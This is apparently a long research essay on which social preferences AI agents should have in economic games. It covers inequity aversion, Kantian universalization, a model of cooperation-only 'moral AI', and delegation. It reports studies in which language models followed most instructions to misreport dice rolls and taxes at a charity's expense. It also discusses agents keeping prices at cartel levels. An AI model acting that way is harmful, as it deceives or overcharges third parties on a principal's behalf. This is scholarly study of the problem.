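The stable weight becomes positive when one player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, as in teamwork. It would be +1/3 if the formula added y/2 instead of subtracting it. A visibly altruistic partner works harder, which encourages the other to work harder too. These figures assume random matching. When r is positive, the stable weight is below r in games like the lake and above r in teamwork.

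Whether a selfish, spiteful or altruistic agent does best therefore depends partly on how much others can find out about its preferences. A person's preferences are hard to observe, but an AI agent's may be easier to discover if the developer publishes the agent's rules or other firms can test the same model beforehand.

### Many agents running one model

Alger and Weibull's theorem is about people, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation. Copies of one model get whatever preferences they have from a common source, which is the condition under which Alger and Weibull expect assortativity. But copies can meet often without r, the index of assortativity, being positive.

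Suppose one model runs 60 percent of the agents in a market and agents meet at random. Each copy meets another copy 60 percent of the time, but an agent running any other model meets a copy just as often, so r is zero. A selfish rival therefore has as many chances to exploit a copy as a copy has to cooperate with another copy.

Now suppose a new model runs only 1 percent of the agents, but 34 percent of its meetings are with its own copies because firms that trade with each other buy from the same supplier. Agents running other models meet the new one less than 1 percent of the time, so r is about 0.33. If the other agents always defect, a new model that always cooperates would earn its users more than its competitors earn theirs, as in the example with r = 1/3. This would help the model spread only if customers chose models based on their users' earnings.

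Copies may also have a selfish reason to cooperate with each other. Two copies with the same instructions may make the same choice, whereas a selfish person who expects a stranger to copy their choice is usually mistaken. An agent that knew it was facing a copy could therefore cooperate without any Kantian preference. It is uncertain how often this would happen, because the models in earlier sections made different choices when their role or the wording changed slightly.

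### People who exploit cooperative machines

AI agents also interact with people, who may treat them differently from how they treat each other. In the nine experiments of *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play four well-known social dilemmas and one new game with either a person or an AI. People expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated less with it. They cooperated less only when it was to their own advantage, and they felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting the AI.

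A later study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared these participants with 604 from the original study in the United States. In the trust game, both players received 30 points if the first mover didn't invest. If the first mover invested, the second could either give back, so that both had 70, or keep all 100. Each participant played once and knew their role. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. The table gives the share of people who cooperated.

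| Choice | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in the trust game | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Give back | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperate in a simultaneous dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The clearest result is for Americans who could give back. They already knew that the other player had trusted them, so doubts about the AI can't explain why they gave back to it less than half as often as to a person. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, giving back in this game requires a β of at least 0.3. If β explains these choices, 75 percent of Americans had a β that high towards a person, but only 34 percent did towards an AI.

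*Homo moralis* would not make this distinction, because the Kantian term contains only the player's own payoff. The American results therefore suggest that much of people's cooperation in these games comes from concern for the other player. A Kantian could reply that a machine couldn't follow the same rule, but would then have to explain who counts as "everyone".

The Japanese results are less clear than the contrast in the table suggests. Japanese participants also gave back less often to the AI than to people, by 10 percentage points, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference that large. In the trust game, the gap between people and machines was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States, but in the dilemma it was not. Japanese participants who had exploited the AI did report more guilt than Americans who had, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared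 with 0.7.

Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in mid-2021, before the public had much experience of chatbots. They told participants that the AI was being developed to care about the outcomes of its decisions much as people do, but did not mention anyone who would benefit from the points it earned. People might be more considerate towards an AI that acts for a small business or a neighbour. The experiments also don't show what happens in repeated dealings, where the AI could retaliate.

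The senior author, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that she expects people to exploit any robot they know will be "cooperative no matter what". If drivers never let self-driving cars join the traffic, she says, those cars will form their own traffic jams.

### Conditional and unconditional cooperation

Only some of the preferences compared here protect an agent from such treatment. The table shows what each agent does in the simultaneous version of the running example when it is certain that the other player will defect.

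| Agent | Choice | Agent's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo economicus* | Defect | 25 | 25 |
| Inequity-averse (any α and β of zero or more) | Defect | 25 | 25 |
| Altruist (a above 0.1875) | Cooperate | 10 | 90 |
| *Homo moralis* (κ above 0.273) | Cooperate | 10 | 90 |

In the four-player public goods game, a *Homo moralis* that contributes everything among three free riders ends up with 8 points, and each free rider with 28. An inequity-averse player grouped with three free riders keeps their 20 points.

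In the running example, moving second protects *Homo moralis* because it defects against a defector when κ is below 1. It is still at risk if it moves first and cooperates before it knows what the other player will do.

Unconditional cooperation may also affect how people learn to behave. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a model by Zimmaro and colleagues (2024) that compares two kinds of AI in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with human-like players. "Samaritan" AIs cooperate with everyone, while "discriminatory" AIs respond to whether the other player is cooperative. The two designs can have different effects on whether cooperation spreads among the human-like players.

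Under the running payoffs, a person who meets a Samaritan AI earns 65 by cooperating and 90 by defecting, so adding more Samaritans never makes cooperation the better choice. With a discriminatory AI, the person earns 65 by cooperating and only 25 by defecting. If all other people defect, cooperating earns more once discriminatory AIs make up more than 27.3 percent of the players a person meets. This assumes that the AI can recognize a cooperator and that people reliably switch to whatever earns more. The comparison could change if people often switch for other reasons.

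### An AI that can only cooperate

In Ao and Wu's own model, people choose an AI to act for them in a one-shot dilemma with another person. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each person sees which AI the other has chosen, but not what the other person wants.

The population contains selfish people and conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators get a bonus b, on top of the points, when both players cooperate. With the running payoffs and b = 40, mutual cooperation is worth 65 + 40 = 105 to a conditional cooperator, more than the 90 from exploiting the other player.

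Without a moral AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if the other player is likely enough to do so. The belief threshold is

(P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S) = 15/30, or 50 percent.

Conditional cooperators all defect if they make up less than half the population, because they can't recognize each other. Everyone then earns 25. The conditional cooperators' preferences don't lower their earnings, since they never act on them.

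A moral AI lets them act on these preferences. Other conditional cooperators see that it must cooperate, so they cooperate too. For the person who adopts it, each meeting with a conditional cooperator who uses an unconstrained AI now ends in mutual cooperation, a gain of 80 including the bonus. Each meeting with a selfish person costs 15, because that person defects whichever AI they see. Adopting the moral AI is therefore worthwhile if the share of conditional cooperators is above

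(P − S)/(R + b − S) = 15/95, or about 15.8 percent.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts it. If all the others did, one who kept an unconstrained AI would still have mutual cooperation with them and could defend against selfish players. Below the belief threshold, there is only one equilibrium, which the table shows for several shares, with payoffs in points and the bonus left out.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Payoff with moral AI | Payoff of other conditional cooperators | Payoff of selfish people |
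|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72% | 32.0 | 36.5 | 43.7 |
| 30% | 56% | 26.5 | 31.8 | 36.0 |
| 20% | 25% | 21.0 | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| 15.8% | 0% | none use it | 25.0 | 25.0 |

When 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators, the moral AI raises everyone's earnings above the 25 points they would otherwise get. But selfish people gain the most, because they exploit its users. Ao and Wu assume, like Alger and Weibull, that preferences with a higher material payoff slowly become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and fewer of those who remain want a moral AI. Once the share is below about 27 percent, the moral AI's users earn fewer than 25 points and choose it only for the bonus.

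The share stops falling at 15.8 percent, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 percent. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating" because its success removes the people who wanted it.

This fits the corollary that random matching and hidden preferences favour selfishness. The moral AI doesn't change who meets whom, so r is still zero.

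The size of the decline depends on what kind of conditional cooperator people are. Suppose they have no bonus but are inequity-averse with α = β = 0.5. Being exploited is then worth −30 to them instead of 10, and the same calculation gives an adoption threshold of 55/95, or 58 percent. The decline would stop much earlier because they dislike earning less than others and so are unwilling to use an AI that others can exploit. If they made up less than 58 percent of the population, nobody would adopt the moral AI in the first place.

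It is also unclear how fast preferences change. Even if selfish people earn more, others could take a generation to become like them, while companies replace AI models every few months. The theoretical model shows which way preferences would be pushed under its assumptions, but there are no data on whether this is already happening.

### Hidden rules, leaks and refusals

Ao and Wu relax three of their assumptions. The first is that everyone can see which AI the other person uses, which is only partly true in practice. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to present an "Agent Card" with its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do. If the other player recognizes the moral AI only half the time, the AI receives less cooperation, and the adoption threshold doubles to 31.6 percent.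 The share of conditional cooperators therefore stops falling at a higher level.

The second assumption is that the moral AI always cooperates. If users can bypass its rule 10 percent of the time, the threshold falls slightly, to 14.7 percent. Others still trust the AI enough to cooperate, while its users can sometimes defend themselves or take advantage of others. This makes the AI more attractive, so people keep using it longer and the share of conditional cooperators falls further. With the running payoffs, this result holds for bypass rates below about 28 percent.

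The third change, which matters most, lets either person refuse to interact after seeing the other's AI, in which case both receive a fixed payoff below R. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 65. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would be refused by everyone and receive only the fixed payoff. Both types earn the same, so the share of conditional cooperators doesn't change.

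The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. If the refusal payoff is 20 points and more than 15.8 percent of people are conditional cooperators, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody refuses and the original decline continues. With the same refusal payoff and a share of conditional cooperators between 5.6 and 10 percent, there is an equilibrium in which they all use the moral AI and refuse everyone else. They avoid exploitation, but they have so few partners that they usually get 20 points, while selfish people get 25 when they trade with each other. At a share of 8 percent, conditional cooperators earn 23.6 points on average and selfish people earn 24.6.

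Selfish people earn at least as much as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium of this version, so refusal can stop the decline but not reverse it. The equilibrium people reach depends on what they expect others to do. A marketplace that admitted only constrained agents could settle those expectations, though Ao and Wu don't model one.

Another protection would be for an AI to commit to cooperating only with AIs that have made the same commitment. Ao and Wu cite work by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) in which players submit programs that can read each other before acting. Such programs can sustain mutual cooperation even in a one-shot dilemma. Unlike the moral AI, they don't require users to cooperate with everybody, but they need far more information about the other player than an Agent Card provides.

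### Does competition select against constraints?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave a simpler reason to expect constrained AI to lose. As Ao and Wu summarize it, an unconstrained system can behave responsibly whenever that is useful and still take profitable actions that a constrained system must pass up. Competition may therefore gradually remove the constraints.

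That argument is sound if other players treat both systems alike. In the running dilemma, defecting earns more against any fixed choice by the other player, so an AI that can't defect is at a disadvantage. But in Ao and Wu's model, conditional cooperators cooperate when they can see that the AI is constrained, and some people choose the constrained AI for that reason. The constrained AI disappears only later, as selfish people become more common.

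The two arguments also imply different remedies. If constraints are only a disadvantage, a developer that adopts them alone will lose customers, and the obvious remedy is to impose the same rules on all developers. If a constraint wins cooperation but exposes those who adopt it to exploitation, it could also survive without a universal rule, provided that others can verify it and its adopters can avoid exploiters.

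The constraints that developers use are narrower than the one in the model. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all prohibit some uses and let customers adjust much of the remaining behaviour. A rule against helping to build weapons, for instance, does not stop an agent from bargaining hard. Such a rule puts its users at little disadvantage in ordinary trade, but it also gives a trading partner no reason to expect cooperation.

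## Whose payoffs an AI agent should count

Every utility function so far includes the player's own payoff. A laboratory subject takes that payoff home as money, but an AI agent that negotiates or sets prices usually earns nothing for itself. Someone has to decide whose payoff counts as the agent's "own" before a developer can choose values for α, β and κ.

### Four readings of "own payoff"

An AI agent's "own payoff" most obviously means that of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. It could also mean the developer's revenue, a score that benefits no one, or nothing at all. The weights mean something different in each case.

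| Whose payoff is "own" | Behindness aversion (α) | Aheadness aversion (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal's | Gives up the user's money so that others don't earn more than the user | Gives up the user's money so that others don't earn less than the user | Considers what the user would get if everyone else's agent did the same |
| The developer's | Resists outcomes in which others, including users, gain more than the developer | Gives up revenue when the developer gains more than others | Considers what the developer would earn if its rivals' agents did the same |
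| A notional score | Avoids a lower score than the other player's | Avoids a higher score than the other player's | Considers the score it would get if the other player copied it |
| Nobody's | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

If an agent's "own" payoff means its principal's, an agent with social preferences is generous or envious with the principal's payoff. In the mini ultimatum game where accepting gives the proposer 80 points and the responder 20, and refusing gives each of them 10, a responding agent with α = 0.5 refuses. Its user loses 10 points because a stranger would have earned more, although the user may feel no envy. In the running example (T = 90, R = 65, P = 25, S = 10), an agent that returns cooperation because of a high β gives up 25 of its user's points.

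The formula also compares only what the two sides gain from the deal. Suppose an agent sells a poor student's bicycle to a rich collector, and the two can share a gain of 100 euros. If β is above 0.5, the agent won't let the student keep more than 50 euros, because the student would then be ahead in this deal.

Few people would want an agent to treat the developer's payoff as its own. A user who gains 1,000 euros from a service that costs 20 is far ahead of the developer, so behindness aversion would give the agent a reason to make its user poorer. But developers do have interests to protect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is a reason to limit what the models do, not to have them maximize revenue.

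Most of the experiments with language models used notional points as payoffs. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that each point was worth a hypothetical 50 cents, and its choices stayed the same when they raised this to $50 or $5,000. Weights estimated from such choices may not apply when a user's savings are at stake. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, for example, Llama 3.3 was far less generous to an AI when advising a person than when playing for itself.

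The remaining possibility, which Ao and Wu adopt, is that the agent has no payoff and no preferences. Their "moral AI" is only a restriction on what the agent can do, and the preferences belong to the human who uses it.

### Delegate, arbitrator or policy

What "own payoff" means depends on the agent's job. For a delegate, which acts for one party, it means that party's payoff. The delegate could still either maximize its principal's money or try to make the choice its principal would make. Ao and Wu imagine users who tell an AI their preferences and beliefs and let it choose for them. In that case, the AI should use the user's α and β. In the running example, a user with β = 0.24 and no other social motive would defect against a cooperator, but an agent with GPT-4o's estimated β of 0.61 would cooperate, imposing a generosity that the user doesn't share.

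An arbitrator decides between two parties and has no payoff of its own. One way to give it a utility function is to add up the utilities of the two parties. If both are inequity-averse with the same weights, whoever is behind loses α for each point of difference and whoever is ahead loses β, so the arbitrator maximizes

total payoff − (α + β) × the gap between the two payoffs.

One of Charness and Rabin's games offers a choice between 400 for each player and 750 for A with 375 for B. With van Leeuwen and Alger's average weights (α = 0.16, β = 0.24), an arbitrator values the equal split at 800 and the unequal one at 975 (1,125 − 150), so it chooses the unequal one. A delegate acting for B with the same weights chooses the equal split.

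If an arbitrator counts the parties' envy, it will favour whichever party minds being behind more, which gives people a reason to exaggerate their resentment. A Kantian arbitrator avoids this problem. If it has κ = 1 and imagines an equal chance of being either party, it maximizes their total payoff. A κ below 1 would also put weight on the arbitrator's own actual payoff, but an arbitrator has none.

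A developer who sets one policy for many users is in a third position, because the policy decides what many agents do at once. Suppose copies of a model act for a share s of the players in a market, players meet at random, and everyone else uses strategy y. If the copies use strategy x, their users earn on average

(1 − s) × π(x, y) + s × π(x, x).

This is the utility function of *Homo moralis* with κ = s, except that here the second term describes real meetings between copies. A developer who cares only about its users' earnings should therefore choose as a Kantian would. If all other agents defect in the running example, unconditional cooperation raises the users' average earnings when s is above 15/55, or 27.3 percent. At s = 0.6, users earn an average of 43 points instead of 25.

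The rival agents' users do even better in that case, earning 64 points by exploiting the copies. If the copies could recognize each other and cooperated only among themselves, their users would earn 49 points and everyone else 25. Such an arrangement benefits those users but may harm people outside the game.

### When sellers universalize

The laboratory games had no outsiders, so universalization could simply cover both players. A market has buyers as well as sellers. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and seller i sells

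a0 − pᵢ + b × pⱼ

units, where pᵢ is the seller's own price and pⱼ the rival's. The number a0 sets the size of the market, and b, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how many buyers a seller gains when the rival raises its price. A seller who universalizes over sellers maximizes

(1 − κ) × pᵢ × (a0 − pᵢ + b × pⱼ) + κ × pᵢ × (a0 − pᵢ + b × pᵢ).

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero, and then setting both prices equal to p, gives a0 − 2p + b(1 + κ)p = 0. The equilibrium price is therefore

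p = a0/(2 − b(1 + κ)),

which rises with κ. The table shows the results for a0 = 10 and b = 0.5. Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they actually pay. The last column gives the price if the sellers universalize over buyers too.

| κ | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Price if buyers count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 6.67 |
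| 0.5 | 8 | 96 | 72 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

At κ = 1 the sellers charge 10, the same price a monopolist who owned both firms would charge. Each seller considers what would happen if every seller did the same, and correctly concludes that they would all earn more. Compared with selfish sellers, they gain 11 between them and the buyers lose 39.

For the last column, the seller imagines an equal chance of being anyone in the market, buyer or seller. If both sellers charge p, profits and buyers' surplus add up to 200 − p²/2, which is largest when p is zero, the cost of production. The same κ therefore lowers prices here, although it raises them when "everyone" means only sellers.

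Other social preferences that cover only the players can also make them kinder to each other at the expense of everyone else. Two altruistic sellers who give each other's profit the same weight as their own also charge 10. Aheadness aversion discourages undercutting, because a seller who undercuts moves ahead of the rival. With β = 0.24, neither seller would undercut a shared price of up to 7.45.

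### What the fine-tuned agents charged

Lu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned rational agent (target κ = 0) and moral agent (target κ = 0.5) in a similar market. Two agents sold competing products for 300 rounds, and each combination of agent and prompt had three runs. Each unit cost 1 to produce, and the number of units that seller i sold was

100 × exp(8 − 4pᵢ)/(exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂) + 1).

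In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both charge 1.47 and together earn 44.6. A monopolist would charge 1.93 for both products and earn 67.5. In every round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own profits, along with its notes on its plans and insights. A "collusive" prompt told it to safeguard long-run profit. A "competitive" prompt encouraged it to explore and mentioned that undercutting the rival increases sales. The table gives the average price in the last 20 rounds.

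| Pair of sellers | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two rational agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |

The order is the opposite of what the theory suggests. For this demand function, the derivation above gives a single-round price of about 1.71 for two sellers with κ = 0.5. The moral agents charged less than that under both prompts, and under the competitive prompt they charged less than selfish competitors should. If one seller raises its price slightly from 1.436, its own profit rises, and it would rise further if the other seller did the same, so a Kantian has even more reason than a selfish seller to raise the price.

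Selfish agents can also charge more than 1.47 when the game is repeated, because each can punish the other for undercutting. The rational agents' higher price under the collusive prompt is therefore consistent with self-interest. Repetition doesn't explain why the moral agents charged less, since they had the same reason to keep prices high and also had a Kantian one.

Lu and colleagues say that the moral agent's low price is consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalized. That is true only if the preference takes buyers' interests into account. But the training examples were all two-player dilemmas, so the agent could not have learned from them to count the interests of anyone outside the game.

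Fine-tuning may instead have somehow made the agent rely more on ideas about fair prices from GPT-4o's earlier training. Or the agent may have become less flexible. Lu and colleagues observed that the moral agent tended to settle on a price and then hardly change it, so its average price may partly reflect where it happened to stop. Three runs are too few to tell which explanation is right. In either case, the low prices are poor evidence that the agent had learned the utility function with κ = 0.5.

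When a moral agent faced a rational one under the collusive prompt, the moral agent charged 1.683 on average and the rational agent 1.656. At those prices, the rational agent would earn about 30.5 per round and the moral agent 28.5, because the cheaper seller attracts more buyers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that agents with chosen preferences could reduce the risk of tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, though they call such implications illustrative. The theory gives a reason for caution about the moral agent, because better training on the same utility function could lead it to charge more.

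### What people ask of a delegate

A delegate that follows its principal's wishes needs to know them, and what people ask for depends on how they can ask. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to roll a die in private ten times and report the results. Each report paid 1 to 6 cents, depending on the number reported, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported the results themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

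| Who reported, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, following an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine trained on a set of examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating feels less wrong when people don't have to spell out what the machine should do.

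It is therefore hard to say what these principals wanted. Most people who reported for themselves were honest, but an agent that took the dial setting literally would conclude that most people wanted it to cheat. A developer who promises that an agent will adopt its user's values has to choose how to ask about those values, and the answer may depend on that choice.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than humans at dice. In a tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and humans 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

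The agents differed much more. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 followed about 95 percent of these instructions in the dice task and 60 percent in the tax task. So these models usually put the principal's payoff ahead of the charity's. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating, but an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best.

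All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may behave differently. They don't necessarily refuse more often, because GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the reminders.

Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This suggests customers may not reward a developer whose agent protects third parties. But 74 percent of the participants in the main dice and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it.

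Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. Köbis and colleagues cite an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and others (2022) in which delegating to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behaviour in a game where a group risks a shared loss. The dice task has no other player to cooperate with, so it measures willingness to lie for profit more than any of the weights α, β and κ.

### Published rules on whose interests count

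AI companies' rules mostly treat an agent as a delegate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls the assistant a tool for empowering users and developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. It gives the most authority to OpenAI's fixed rules, followed by OpenAI's adjustable rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Text that reaches the model through a tool or a quotation has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. The model should therefore treat a message that arrives this way from another company's agent as information rather than obey it.

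This ranking determines whose instructions the model follows, not whose payoffs it should count. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to sell to its customers. The customer is the "user", but the shop's instructions have more authority, so the chatbot may have to bargain against the person it is talking to. OpenAI gives businesses this freedom partly because it expects those that restrict their customers too much to lose out to competitors. That argument is weakest where sellers' agents have stopped competing. It may also be unclear whom the model is serving. OpenAI notes that in other companies' applications it can't tell whether there is a user separate from the business.

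An AI agent takes third parties' interests into account mainly by following prohibitions. OpenAI's fixed rules mostly ban conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking itself. An agreement between sellers to fix prices would usually be illegal, and the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in August 2024 over an algorithmic pricing scheme for rented homes. But if two agents end up charging 8 instead of 6.67 without an agreement, it is much less clear that they have broken a rule.

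Ao and Wu say that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure, with non-negotiable "hard constraints" that take priority over the behaviour customers can adjust.

OpenAI's rules quoted here are from the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. The company acknowledged in that version that its models did not yet fully follow the rules. That December, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

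An agent that uses a weight such as a β of 0.3 will harm the other side if its principal gains enough, but it will also make small sacrifices that no rule demands. An agent under a prohibition won't break it for any gain, but can otherwise bargain as hard as its principal likes. In the two-seller market, agents that maximized their principals' profits within the law, without colluding, would charge 6.67. Buyers would be better off with them than with agents that universalized only over sellers.

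## Arguments for and against each preference profile

Experiments can show which weights people have and which ones developers can train into an agent, but not which ones an agent should have. Lu and colleagues, for instance, judge their trained agents by whether their choices fit the intended preferences, respond to payoffs and stay stable across prompts. Both a selfish agent and a Kantian one could meet all three criteria.

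Choosing a profile therefore requires a moral argument as well as data. Each of the six main candidates rests on at least one premise that an opponent can reasonably reject.

### Copying human preferences

One proposal is to give the agent the preferences that people already have.

1. People's choices reveal how they weigh their own payoffs against other people's.
2. An AI agent that acts among people should weigh payoffs as they do.
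3. The agent should therefore have the weights that experiments measure, such as van Leeuwen and Alger's averages of α = 0.16, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10.

The attraction of giving an AI the preferences people already have is that nobody has to decide which moral theory is right, and people would find the AI's behaviour familiar. The Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's judgements about dilemmas for driverless cars, had a similar aim. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) object in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* that this approach may capture preferences that depend on circumstance or personal bias.

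People also differ too much for an average to represent them. Suppose the other player in the running example (T = 90, R = 65, P = 25, S = 10) is certain to cooperate. An agent with the average weights is nearly indifferent, preferring to cooperate by only 0.7 points. But both groups in van Leeuwen and Alger's two-type model have a clear preference. The 62 percent of people with a β of 0.35 prefer cooperating by 9.5 points, and the 38 percent with a β of zero prefer defecting by 18.5.

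The preferences it would copy include envy. With α = 0.16 and no other social motive, an agent would pay up to 14 cents of its user's money to make a richer stranger lose a euro. Spite is less common, but in the version of the model with logarithmic utility, 41 percent of subjects have a β of −0.29. If every euro counted equally, an agent with that β would pay up to 22 cents to make a poorer stranger lose a euro.

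Even a preference that everyone shared might not be worth copying. In Alger and Weibull's theory, evolution favours the κ that matches how often people meet their own type. That may explain why people have some Kantian concern, but it is no reason to give a trading program the same amount. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, restate David Hume's general point that facts never imply what ought to be without some further value or goal. Premise 2 supplies that value, so it needs its own defence.

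Premise 1 also has a problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices mix people's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. A system that learns from what people click on may infer that they want to keep scrolling when they actually want contact with friends.

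The best reply is to copy only those preferences that people would endorse on reflection. Few people would endorse paying to make a stranger poorer. Economists have tried similar repairs, for example by leaving out choices that people make while addicted. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, someone then has to decide which conditions distort a choice, and can't do so from the choices alone. They would rather have AI systems record why people value things, though they concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical. The reply improves the proposal, but the moral justification then comes from reflection, and the measured weights are only a starting point.

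### Inequity aversion

The moral case for inequity aversion appeals to fairness.

1. It is unfair when some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own.
2. An agent should give up something to prevent unfairness.
3. An agent with positive α and β does this.
4. The agent should therefore have positive α and β.

How much total well-being to give up for equality is a separate question. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a family with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to a city, the children's well-being is 20 and 10. If it moves to a suburb, their well-being is 25 and 9. Nagel calls choosing the city egalitarian. An arbitrator that subtracts (α + β) times the gap from the total would choose the city only if α + β is above 0.67. Van Leeuwen and Alger's average α and β add up to 0.40, so an arbitrator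 with typical human weights would choose the suburb.

The main objection to premise 1 is about levelling down. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is always an improvement in one respect. Parfit gives the example of blinding everyone who can see, which would make people more equal and help nobody. In a milder case, from the mini ultimatum game, an agent with α above 0.17 and no other social motive refuses the 80-20 split, which closes a gap of 60 points but leaves both players with only 10.

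An egalitarian can agree that refusing is wrong on balance, because equality is not the only thing that matters. An agent with α = 0.1, for instance, accepts the 20 points. But a lower α doesn't answer the objection that there is nothing good about closing a gap if nobody gains, because the agent still subtracts 6 points for the gap.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin replies that the objection rests on an unstated principle he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He gives two reasons to doubt it. Many people would think it bad if the wicked fared better than the good, even if making the wicked worse off helped no one. And a policy can change which people are born, so future people can have poorer lives even though none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

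If Temkin is right, equality can have some value even when it benefits nobody. But he doesn't show that closing a gap of 60 points is worth 80 points of joint welfare. His view also doesn't support an aversion to being behind in particular, because an impartial egalitarian cares about a gap whoever is behind, while α applies only to the agent's own shortfall.

Another egalitarian view avoids the objection. Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, think inequality is unjust when it results from wrongdoing, such as giving some people less than their fair share, but not bad in itself. An agent with this view might refuse a low offer that a person chose but accept the same split from a random device. This behavior is closer to reciprocity than to a fixed α, and it fits the finding that people mind having less than others mainly when someone has caused it.

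The strongest reply is that being ready to refuse an unfair offer can prevent it from being made. If a proposer expects refusal with probability q, demanding 80 points yields 80 − 70q on average, while an equal split yields 50. A selfish proposer should therefore offer half if q is above 43 percent. In van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, only 12 percent of people refused the unequal split. AI agents that always refuse it would have to replace about 35 percent of responders before selfish proposers switched to offering half.

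A single agent can benefit sooner if proposers recognize it. An agent known to refuse gets 50 points instead of the 20 it would get by accepting, while an agent that refuses without warning gets 10. If everyone else is selfish, refusing therefore yields more points on average than accepting when proposers recognize the agent more than a quarter of the time. But a purely selfish user would want the same policy, so the deterrence argument supports a visible threat to refuse, whatever the agent's motive.

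Inequity aversion still has an advantage over other threats, because two inequity-averse agents can always agree on an equal split. Neither refuses half, however large its α. If both instead threatened to refuse anything below 70 percent, they would never reach a deal.

The remaining weakness concerns people who are not in the comparison. In the previous section's market, each seller has no costs and sells 10 − p + 0.5 × the rival's price. If both charge the same price p, a seller who cuts it by a small amount gains 1.5p − 10 in profit for each unit of the cut and moves 2p − 10 ahead of the rival. The seller therefore won't undercut if

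β ≥ (1.5p − 10)/(2p − 10).

With β = 0.5, this holds for every price from 6.67 to 10, the monopoly price. Two agents that are fair to each other can therefore keep prices as high as a cartel would, at the buyers' expense.

### Joint welfare

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximizing the sum. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) places it in a long tradition that treats impartiality as the mark of moral judgement. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out the argument's premises.

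1. One prospect is better than another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it, given an equal chance of being anyone affected.
2. A rational observer ranks prospects by expected utility.
3. If the observer had to take a particular person's place, tastes included, the observer would rank prospects by how good they are for that person.
4. The better prospect is therefore the one with the larger sum of individual utilities.
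5. An AI agent should choose the better prospect.

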